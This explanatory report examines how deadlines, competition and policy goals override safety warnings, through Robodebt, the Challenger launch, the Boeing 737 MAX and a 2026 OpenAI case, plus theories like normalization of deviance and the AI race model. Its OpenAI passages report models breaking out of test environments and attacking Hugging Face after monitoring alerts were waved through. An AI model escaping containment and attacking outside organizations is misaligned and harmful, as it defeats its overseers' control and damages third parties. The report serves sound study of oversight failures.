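# Commercial and political pressure overriding safety warnings before AI failures

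## What counts as a safety warning overridden by pressure

People who build or run automated systems often learn how those systems might fail before anyone else does, and some of them warn others. Their managers sometimes go ahead anyway because a release date is close, a rival is catching up, money is short or a minister wants results. Researchers have studied this pattern for decades in aviation, spaceflight, medicine and the energy industry. More recently, former employees, journalists and official inquiries have described it in self-driving cars, social media, automated welfare decisions and the laboratories that build large AI models.

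A case from 2026 is typical. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, reported for The New York Times that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the full article, reprinted in DT Next, executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI startup Hugging Face and other organizations.

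This appears to be a case of a deadline overriding a warning before a disaster, but confirming it would require knowing whether the emails described the weakness that the models later used or only a similar one, and whether the executives would have acted if no release had been due. The messages the newspaper saw are good evidence that the employees raised the alarm. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees themselves, who spoke anonymously, and OpenAI's spokesperson says the company takes such concerns seriously.

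### Warning, override and production pressure

*Speaking up to prevent harm* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) defines "safety voice", a term used by psychologists who study accidents, as speaking up about safety to prevent accidents and physical harm. In this report, a warning must also be specific and come before the failure, but it can concern non-physical harm, such as a wrongful debt. A warning is overridden if it reached someone able to act and that person rejected it or did nothing about it.

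Under that definition, an override may or may not be a mistake. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) sorts pilots' and air traffic controllers' responses to concerns into six types: implementing, declining, questioning, elaborating, dismissing, and "token listening", where the listener agrees aloud and then does nothing. It classifies only dismissing and token listening as failures to engage. Declining can be the right response. After birds disabled US Airways flight 1549 in 2009, a controller offered the captain a runway. The captain said the plane could not reach it and landed in the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

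The same researchers cite *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021), in which 82 of 172 cockpit transcripts from before accidents contained only effective listening and 33 contained repeated poor listening. Many accidents therefore happened after people had taken warnings seriously, so a disaster that follows a warning does not by itself show that anybody ignored it.

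The usual definition of production pressure, "overt or covert pressures and incentives" on staff to put production ahead of safety, comes from a 1994 survey of anesthesiologists by David Gaba and colleagues. Carayon (2007) quotes it in *Production Pressures* and gives the example of a hospital anesthesiologist who was already supervising three operations when a colleague called in sick. The service asked him to cover one more short procedure. He protested, gave in, and injected the wrong muscle relaxant, an error he had never made before. The patient recovered. Nobody had told him to be careless, and Carayon thinks some of the pressure was probably his own sympathy for a patient who had already arrived. Carayon concedes that it is difficult to prove the pressure caused the error, and the same difficulty arises in almost every larger case.

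For organizations, the Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Threat* lists more visible signs: deadlines based on overly optimistic assumptions, excessive budget pressure, leaders who relax procedures when work falls behind, and rewards that favor output. It distinguishes production pressure from normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for a group's gradual acceptance of departures from its own safety expectations.

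### Where the pressure comes from

Pressure comes mainly from deadlines, competitors, cost targets and policy goals, and each leaves different traces. A deadline appears in schedules and emails, and the organization that set it can usually move it. A competitor's product is outside the organization's control, and its influence tends to show up only in strategy papers or in what outsiders infer. For instance, the security executive Joshua Saxe told the Times that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure", but this is only his informed opinion. Cost pressure often shows up as a missing resource, like the spare anesthesiologist in Carayon's hospital. A policy goal may involve no profit, and officials push a scheme through because a government wants the results it promises.

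Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare, shows how quickly the four become hard to tell apart. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded money if they failed to.

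The flaw is in averaging income over the whole year. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings for the other 13 fortnights, their average was A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The system therefore inferred A$13,000 of undeclared income in the fortnights when they earned nothing.

The scheme was meant to recover overpayments, but it was also a measure in the 2015–16 budget, with a deadline and expected savings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blames both a "rushed and unrealistic timetable" and a senior manager's pressure on staff to stay within early cost predictions.

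### How organizations override a warning

Sarens and Nuijten studied how managers respond when internal auditors warn that a software project is failing. They distinguish between managers who don't hear the bad news, those who ignore it and those who overrule it. For safety warnings, it is more useful to distinguish four kinds of override, because each leaves different records.

In the clearest kind of override, someone with authority considers the warning and rejects it. The reply that OpenAI's executives reportedly gave comes close to this.

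A manager can also acknowledge a concern and put it off. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director at the department that designed Robodebt, expressed reservations that the proposal was going forward without input from policy, legal or outside experts. Her director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt under time pressure to push the proposal forward, according to Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

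Other warnings never reach the people making the decision. The department responsible for welfare policy had said that Robodebt needed new legislation, but the papers for the ministers who approved the scheme in March 2015 did not mention this. The ministers worked mainly from summaries, and the scheme was one of 51 proposals in a single portfolio's submission. Such a case counts as an override only if the person who held the warning back could have acted on it. Otherwise, the organization failed in a different way.

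Finally, people can make a warning irrelevant by changing the rule it relies on, or the document that others check against the rule. The policy department had objected to averaging incomes. In February 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two of the department's officers that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. He then deleted the proposal's reference to averaging and added a sentence saying that the scheme would not change how the government assessed income. The proposal no longer mentioned the practice the department had objected to, but the scheme still averaged incomes. The Commission found that Withnell's conduct was corrupt. It also found that the two officers understood within weeks that the scheme still involved averaging, and had by then come to believe that averaging was lawful.

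### The five questions

Whether pressure overrode a warning in a particular case comes down to five questions:

1. Did someone name the hazard?
2. Did the warning reach a person with authority to act?
3. Did that person fail to act on it?
4. Was pressure the reason?
5. Did that hazard cause the harm?

Naming the hazard matters because some people in almost any large organization are uneasy about something, and after a disaster general unease is easy to mistake for foresight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a captain's report that left out the hazard. The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed in 2018, the flight-control software forced the nose down while another crew was flying the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches would stop it. The captain afterwards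 logged the warning messages that had appeared, but not the nose-down movement or the switches, so the next crew did not know what it was facing.

A warning counts here only if it reached people who could act on it, because otherwise we learn little from it about how leaders weigh safety. In November 2014 the policy department received legal advice that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", but LSJ notes that the royal commission on Robodebt found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. The policy department raised its concerns later, so the scheme as a whole meets this test, although the advice did not meet it in November 2014.

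This section asks explicitly whether anyone acted on the warning because warnings that worked seldom become news. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security concerns that its own researchers had raised. OpenAI presumably faced pressure to release the model too, but it acted on the warning.

The motive is the hardest thing to establish. *Safety listening in organizations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) found 36 terms and definitions for how people respond to safety concerns. Most framed the response by the listener's motives, as if anyone who fails to act must have wanted not to hear. Often the cause is an honest mistake. The Commission accepted that two of the officials who developed Robodebt honestly believed that it involved no new kind of averaging and so needed no new law. Their failure to act on the legal objection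 was an error that can be explained without pressure.

Even two well-equipped inquiries can disagree about this. The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had at some point expressed a wish to avoid legislation, and that this led some officials to find a dishonest way round it. The other inquiry, by the Commission, heard Morrison deny this under oath and believed him, and every official it questioned on the point said he had never told them so. It attributed the pressure to lower-level sources, the timetable and the senior manager, and also listed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law as a factor. The most useful evidence of motive is a decision-maker's own statement, made at the time, that there is a date to meet, so the reported reply from OpenAI's executives matters more than the later opinions of outsiders.

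The last question excludes warnings that were real and badly handled but concerned something other than the failure. In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems, and OpenAI's security chief called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and the company paid them $6,500. His first response may reflect attitudes to security at OpenAI, but Hacktron had not warned that models would escape from their tests.

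The employees' warning about monitoring is much closer to what happened, but it is not an exact match. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Better monitoring might have helped, but in that instance the tool worked and the staff made the wrong decision.

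### What each kind of record can show

How firmly anyone can answer the five questions depends on who collected the evidence and with what powers.

| Kind of record | Who produces it | What its makers can obtain | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official investigation | Crash investigators, anti-corruption bodies | Documents, technical data, compelled testimony | Private hearings; matters outside the legal remit |
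| Public inquiry | Royal commissions, legislative committees | Documents and witnesses, often in public | Sealed chapters; facts that do not suit a partisan author |
| Company-commissioned report | A law or engineering firm that the company pays | Whatever the company and its staff hand over | Anything outside the scope the client agreed |
| Court evidence | Litigants and prosecutors | Internal documents, testimony under oath | Settled claims and sealed exhibits |
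| Leak | An employee, usually through a journalist | Original documents, without any power to demand more | Whatever the leaker left out |
| Insider interview | Journalists and researchers | Memories of conversations that left no paper | The speaker's identity and grievances |
| Survey | Researchers, regulators, employers | Voluntary answers from many people | The facts of any single event |
| Statistical study | Researchers | Patterns across many organizations or events | The reason for any one decision |
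| Experiment | Researchers | A controlled comparison of causes | How people behave when the danger is real |

The Australian government gave the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme over 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified over 303 hours of hearings, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received about 600,000 pages on the 737 MAX and conducted two dozen official interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its final report, which is a reason to judge the documents it reproduces separately from the staff's descriptions of them.

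Legal powers also come with restrictions. The anti-corruption commission questioned more than 40 witnesses but held no public hearings, and its inquiry began from a sealed section of the royal commission's report. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities. Key admissions it obtained are inadmissible in criminal proceedings, and it referred nobody for prosecution.

OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This admission should be taken seriously because companies rarely volunteer such things without cause. But OpenAI also chose which signals to describe, and the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight" suggests that nobody could fairly have been expected to see them.

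In the survey that Carayon cites, 49% of anesthesiologists had seen a colleague pressured to work in a way they considered unsafe. This is good evidence that such pressure is common, but it isn't evidence about any particular patient. Experiments can isolate a cause, but only if participants believe a staged danger is real. According to Pandolfo and colleagues, only two of 46 empirical studies of safety listening observed real behavior.

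Most of the detailed case records exist because something went wrong, so they leave out warnings that managers ignored without harm (selection on the outcome). Readers who already know the outcome also tend to find it more predictable than it was (hindsight bias).

### Systems without machine learning

Robodebt and the software on the 737 MAX belong in the same study as the AI laboratories, although neither system learned from data. Robodebt applied a division sum. Boeing's system, MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and false readings played a critical part in two crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators with legal powers spent years on both cases, whereas the account of OpenAI's ignored warning rests for now on anonymous employees and messages that one newspaper saw. The cases also raise the same organizational questions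 about what people knew, whom they told, and why the work continued.

An engineer could point to MCAS's single sensor, and a lawyer to the section of the law that averaging breached. It is harder to point to a comparable flaw in a large AI model, because its behavior comes out of training and its makers discover much of it only by testing. OpenAI's employees could say that nobody was watching the tests closely enough, but they could hardly have said what the models would do. Warnings will therefore tend to be vaguer, and executives will find it easier to say afterwards that nobody had named the hazard.

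## Theories of why organizations override warnings

Several theories explain how people who want to avoid an accident can still override a warning about one. They differ mainly on how well those people understand the danger. According to Diane Vaughan and the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, an organization can slowly become less aware of a risk while everyone in it acts in good faith. In economic theories, someone who sees the risk clearly may still go ahead if other people would bear most of the harm, or if a rival would otherwise win.

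### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup, but both rings in one joint failed to hold back the hot gas.

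The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, traced the problem back to a 1977 test. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected their joints to tighten under pressure, but in the test they opened. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wanted a redesign. But Thiokol did not think the movement would cause serious trouble, and the basic design stayed the same.

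Vaughan called what happened next the normalization of deviance. Engineers first treat an anomaly as a sign of danger, then analyze it and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The shuttle flies again and returns safely, sometimes with the same damage, and everyone comes to expect the damage. The next anomaly then has to be worse than the last to cause alarm.

In February 1984, for example, a shuttle came back with two eroded primary rings. Engineers had not designed the rings to touch hot gas. But Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a ring still sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches missing. Marshall concluded that the erosion was no reason to stop flying. This changed the standard from no erosion to erosion within a margin of 0.005 inches.

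In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far, and hot gas got past primary rings. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". After a flight that April, inspectors found that a primary ring in a nozzle joint had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. It had never sealed, and only the backup ring had held. The engineers explained that the maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and that a leak test at higher pressure would catch the ones that didn't. Thiokol and NASA both knew that the high-pressure test also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, which made erosion more common, but they accepted this.

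Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded to the April damage with a "launch constraint", a formal status for serious safety problems. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the planned launch time. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of them, explained that cold rubber would seal the joint more slowly. In a bench test the year before, a rubber ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap widened, while a ring at 50°F had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

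The evidence had a weak point, because soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when NASA asked him to. According to testimony published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Mulloy disputed the recommendation and George Hardy, another Marshall manager, said it appalled him, though Hardy added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. Then Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

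Lund explained that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." This reversal of the burden of proof probably mattered more than any single remark. Nobody had flown at such temperatures, so neither side could prove much, and whichever side had to prove its case was going to lose.

Engineers had warned of the hazard that destroyed the shuttle, and their warning reached people who could have stopped the launch. But Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass it to the next level of management, and the presidential commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. It is less clear whether pressure caused the override. Boisjoly believed his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch, but Mason said the comments from Marshall made little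 difference to him.

### Did the managers break the rules?

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes studying the three most controversial apparent rule violations in the Challenger case and finding that all of them complied with NASA's procedures. A waiver, for instance, was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and found grounds for an exception to a launch constraint. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked the investigators when they saw it on the booster charts, also appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts. Vaughan had begun with the same assumption as the popular account, that managers knew the launch was dangerous and broke NASA's rules to stay on schedule.

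She also found that engineers and managers had usually agreed. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that accepted the erosion. Vaughan concluded that the disaster was a mistake and not misconduct, and gave three reasons why nobody had corrected it:

- Each decision to accept some damage became a precedent for the next, until people shared a belief that the joints were safe enough.
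- Engineers and managers both regarded compromises between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of the job, so production pressure worked without anyone having to order a shortcut.
- Information shrank as it moved upward. Day-long arguments at the lowest level of review became two pages and ten minutes at the top.

Vaughan had far more time than the presidential commission, which had to finish within months, and she used over 122,000 pages of NASA documents. She also points out that NASA often delayed launches, including Challenger's, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its managers would sacrifice anything for the schedule.

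Still, Vaughan's account explains the years before 1986 better than the night before the Challenger launch. She argues that when Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in July 1985, NASA's staff would have read the word as a routine label for a type of failure. But the same memo described his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is not routine language. When Vaughan showed Boisjoly her manuscript, he objected, "You make us sound like puppets." The commission found that, under NASA's own rules, Marshall should have told higher managers about the launch constraint, and apparently did not.

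### Standards that move with the schedule

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that engineers could not work fast enough to meet both the launch schedule and the original, conservative safety standards. In his view, people therefore altered the standards, "often with apparently logical arguments", until the next flight met them.

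His best example is the shuttle's main engine. The original rule certified an engine for only half the running time that two test engines had survived. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the new limit for the blades became 1,375 seconds, which eliminated the safety factor of two. Officials then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, not a cracked one.

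Feynman found the same reasoning in the treatment of the O-rings. Erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. There is no safety factor in that case, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

Feynman likened flying with eroded O-rings to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejects the comparison because NASA's engineers had analyzed the damage and believed that it was safe to fly. The two positions are not far apart, because people can sincerely believe a bad analysis. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000 and its working engineers at about 1 in 100, and Feynman accepted that the managers might have believed their figure. The flight record could not have shown which estimate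 was right, because even if the true risk was 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance that all 24 flights before Challenger's would survive.

It is harder to show that the schedule caused a particular change. In March 1983, about a week before a launch, NASA waived its requirement for a backup on the booster joints. Two NASA managers told the presidential commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied that this was the purpose.

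The shuttle's flight software is an exception. Feynman found no decline in its standards, although it belonged to the same agency and had the same launch schedule. A separate group tested every release as a suspicious customer would, and the programmers treated each error the group found as serious. Schedule pressure evidently doesn't lower standards everywhere, and independent testing may be one reason it didn't do so here.

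### Drift toward the boundary

At NASA, people met to discuss the damage and recorded their reasons for accepting it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how an organization can also become dangerous without anyone discussing the danger.

He imagines people at work moving in a space with three boundaries. If they cross the first, the business fails financially. If they cross the second, the workload becomes unbearable. If they cross the third, they lose control of the process and may have an accident. Managers push work away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and workers move away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Both movements lead toward the third. People are always trying small variations in how they work, and the ones that save money or effort tend to become routine.

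Backup safeguards can hide this drift. Someone who skips one of several precautions usually sees no bad result, but whether it was safe to skip depends on what other people have skipped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People in different departments and companies had made separate decisions about the ship's design, load, timetable and docking. Each was trying to save time or money, and none could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thinks that if the final error had not happened, another would probably have set off the same accident later.

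Rasmussen is therefore skeptical of some obvious remedies. Punishing whoever broke a rule achieves little, because workers rarely follow instructions exactly, so investigators can nearly always find a violation. A wider safety margin may disappear as people adapt to it. Safety campaigns help only while they counter the pressure for efficiency. He would prefer to make the boundary visible and let people practice working near it.

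The theory is difficult to test because "drift" could describe the run-up to almost any accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the theory into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift Rasmussen described. This shows the theory is coherent, but the modelers built the pressures into the simulation, so it can't show how often real organizations behave this way.

### When going ahead pays

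An organization's incentives can lead it to override a warning even if everybody understands the risk. Suppose that delaying a product would cost a firm $1 million. An engineer warns of a flaw with a 2% chance of causing $100 million in harm, of which the firm would have to pay a tenth. Assume also that the delay would fix the flaw and cost nobody else anything.

The expected harm is 2% of $100 million, or $2 million. The firm's share is $0.2 million, less than the $1 million cost of waiting, so it launches. Society as a whole would have been better off with the delay.

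Liability changes this result once the firm pays at least half of the harm, because its expected cost then reaches $1 million. But even a law that makes the firm pay for all of the harm may not be enough. A firm with only $30 million can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is $0.6 million and it still launches.

Bonuses matter because individual managers make a firm's decisions. A manager might get $50,000 for launching on time and lose $500,000 in future earnings if the harm occurred. With a 2% chance of harm, the manager's expected loss is $10,000, so the manager gains financially by launching even if the firm is fully liable and its shareholders would rather wait. Uber's self-driving unit reportedly tied bonuses to milestones, and the Tempe crash is a case in which to examine whether those bonuses affected decisions.

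Suppose the managers think there is only a one in four chance that the engineer is right, and no risk if the engineer is wrong. The expected harm falls to $0.5 million, so launching is the better choice even for society, and overriding the warning would be reasonable.

It might be more reasonable to first run a test that would reveal whether the engineer is right. If the test has a one in four chance of confirming the flaw, and a $1 million delay would then avoid $2 million of expected harm, the test is worth up to $250,000 to society. It is worth nothing to a firm that pays a tenth of the harm, because that firm would launch whatever the result. Such a firm has no financial reason to find out whether its engineers are right, which may be a bigger problem than the decision to launch.

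Real managers seldom have an agreed probability to put into such a calculation. NASA's estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. If managers can choose which estimate to believe, incentives may work by making the comforting one more attractive. In that case, the managers will be sincere when they say they thought the product was safe.

### Racing to the precipice

In the calculation above, the firm launches because others bear the harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that competitors may take large risks even when a disaster would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

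In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety makes a team more likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

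The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with *µ*, because when *µ* is high, skill decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

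If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones cut safety to compensate. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader sets its safety level, *s*, according to its lead over the second team, *Δ*. The second team could overtake only by accepting a success rate of *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the second team, where *e* is the share of a success's value it loses if the leader wins instead. The second team stops trying to overtake once the leader's safety falls to *Δ*/*e*, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions.

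The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowledge makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. With five teams that know nothing about any team's capability, halving the enmity between them cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

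The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, equal enmity between all teams, and a direct trade of safety for speed. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that capability could be uncertain, enmity could vary, and teams might adjust to each other over time instead of jumping straight to the equilibrium. A commenter in LessWrong's *ai arms race* objected that an AI needs some safety to work at all, so developers would have a reason to take precautions even in a race, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Real AI companies also release one product after another, so a company that loses one round can compete in the next, and one that causes harm may lose customers.

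The model's biggest limitation in explaining overridden warnings is that it treats each team as one person who knows exactly how much risk they are taking, so it leaves out engineers who give warnings and managers who misunderstand them.

### Applying the theories to AI developers

*Reflections on safety* (2024), an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer on the OECD's AI policy site, applies Feynman's criticisms to companies that build general-purpose AI. It argues that these companies are racing to train larger models and putting risk evaluation second, and that their models often behave in ways they did not expect, as the O-rings did when they eroded. It offers the US Navy's SUBSAFE program as a better example. The program certifies submarine hulls and has not lost a certified submarine since 1963.

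The comparison with the O-rings is useful but incomplete. NASA's engineers knew that the rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion showed that something had gone wrong. AI developers often have no such specification. They decide for themselves what a model must not do in testing, and they can revise the list. Feynman's theory may therefore be easier to test on them than Vaughan's, because researchers can compare successive versions of a company's safety criteria with its release dates.

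### What would tell the theories apart

All of these theories predict that organizations under pressure will sometimes override warnings, so an override alone isn't evidence for one theory over the others. They differ in what else they predict the records will show.

| Theory | What the records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Staff first treated the anomaly as dangerous, then accepted worse versions of it, and engineers mostly agreed | The hazard was new, or experts had objected throughout |
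| Shifting standards | Criteria loosened shortly before a date that the product would otherwise have missed | Criteria stayed fixed, or changed without regard to dates |
| Drift | Several safeguards weakened in separate departments, and nobody saw the whole | One informed person made the decision |
| Incentives | Decision-makers understood the risk, or avoided checking, and others bore the cost | They went ahead although they stood to lose more than they gained |
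| Race | Precautions fell when a rival came close and recovered when it fell behind | Precautions fell just as much without a rival |

More than one theory can be true of the same case. What OpenAI's executives reportedly told employees worried about monitoring fits the incentive theory, and it would also fit the race theory if the release date depended on what competitors were doing. The on-call staff's later decision to let the flagged evaluation continue could have been normalization of deviance, but only if they had seen similar alerts before and learned to accept them. OpenAI's log of earlier alerts would probably be enough to determine whether they had.

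## The Boeing 737 MAX in the congressional investigation

The argument over Challenger's O-rings peaked in one night, but Boeing engineers raised doubts about the 737 MAX's flight-control software over almost four years, mostly in emails to colleagues who did not run the program. After two MAX aircraft crashed, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained Boeing's internal documents, so the public can read many of those doubts and some of the answers.

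### What the software did

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher than on earlier models. In some steep maneuvers, this placement tended to push the nose up, which could make the wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

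Each MAX had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. Boeing had already put a more cautious version of MCAS on a refueling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick. On the MAX, Boeing did not consider an unwanted activation dangerous enough to need a second sensor. It assumed pilots would treat it like a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already knew, and respond within four seconds.

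In March 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if a part failed.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157.

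### Airbus, Southwest and the simulator

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and that a new plane was probably the right answer. That spring, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August Boeing had committed to the MAX. One industry analyst estimated that fitting new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

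Airlines would save money if their 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. Moody's estimated Boeing's profit on each MAX at $12–15 million, so the discount would have cut that profit by roughly 7–8%.

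Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In May 2013 he listed MCAS among the risks to that objective. Weeks later, employees discussing how to describe MCAS warned in their minutes that emphasizing it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS internally and present it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed to the plan.

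On March 30, 2016, hours after Boeing's program leaders approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

### The warnings and their answers

In 2012 Boeing tested an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, in a simulator. One test pilot dealt with it in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the outcome "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures likely to kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. On November 1 an engineer emailed two test pilots to ask whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognize it quickly enough.

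This mattered because FAA guidance says that no single faulty part should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a design that relied on a single sensor would have been very hard to reconcile with the higher rating. Boeing kept the lower rating. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives saw the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, which Boeing said it was not required to do.

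Boeing also rejected two additions to the flight deck. One was an MCAS warning light, included in a November 2012 design memo, which Boeing later dropped because an existing light would cover the same failure. The warning light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, not when it activated wrongly, so it would not have alerted either crew to the fault, but pilots would have learned from it that MCAS existed.

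The other proposal was synthetic airspeed, a computed speed that a plane can check against its measured speed. A Boeing engineer asked for it in February 2013. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. This is the clearest case of managers rejecting a safety proposal for commercial reasons. However, synthetic airspeed is less certain to have prevented a crash, because the request was about airspeed and not MCAS.

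On December 17, 2015, an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked colleagues whether they were "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures." Boeing still delivered the plane with MCAS dependent on one sensor. Teal said that when he approved the redesign three months after the engineer's question, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised. This fits Rasmussen's account of drift, in which nobody sees how separate decisions combine.

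The doubts became more specific after a test flight on June 13, 2016, when MCAS worked against the pilot's adjustments. On June 15 an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue and was told it probably wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Participants in a review meeting on June 22 decided there was "no need to redesign", because other systems would also react to a false reading and the effect of MCAS was small in comparison.

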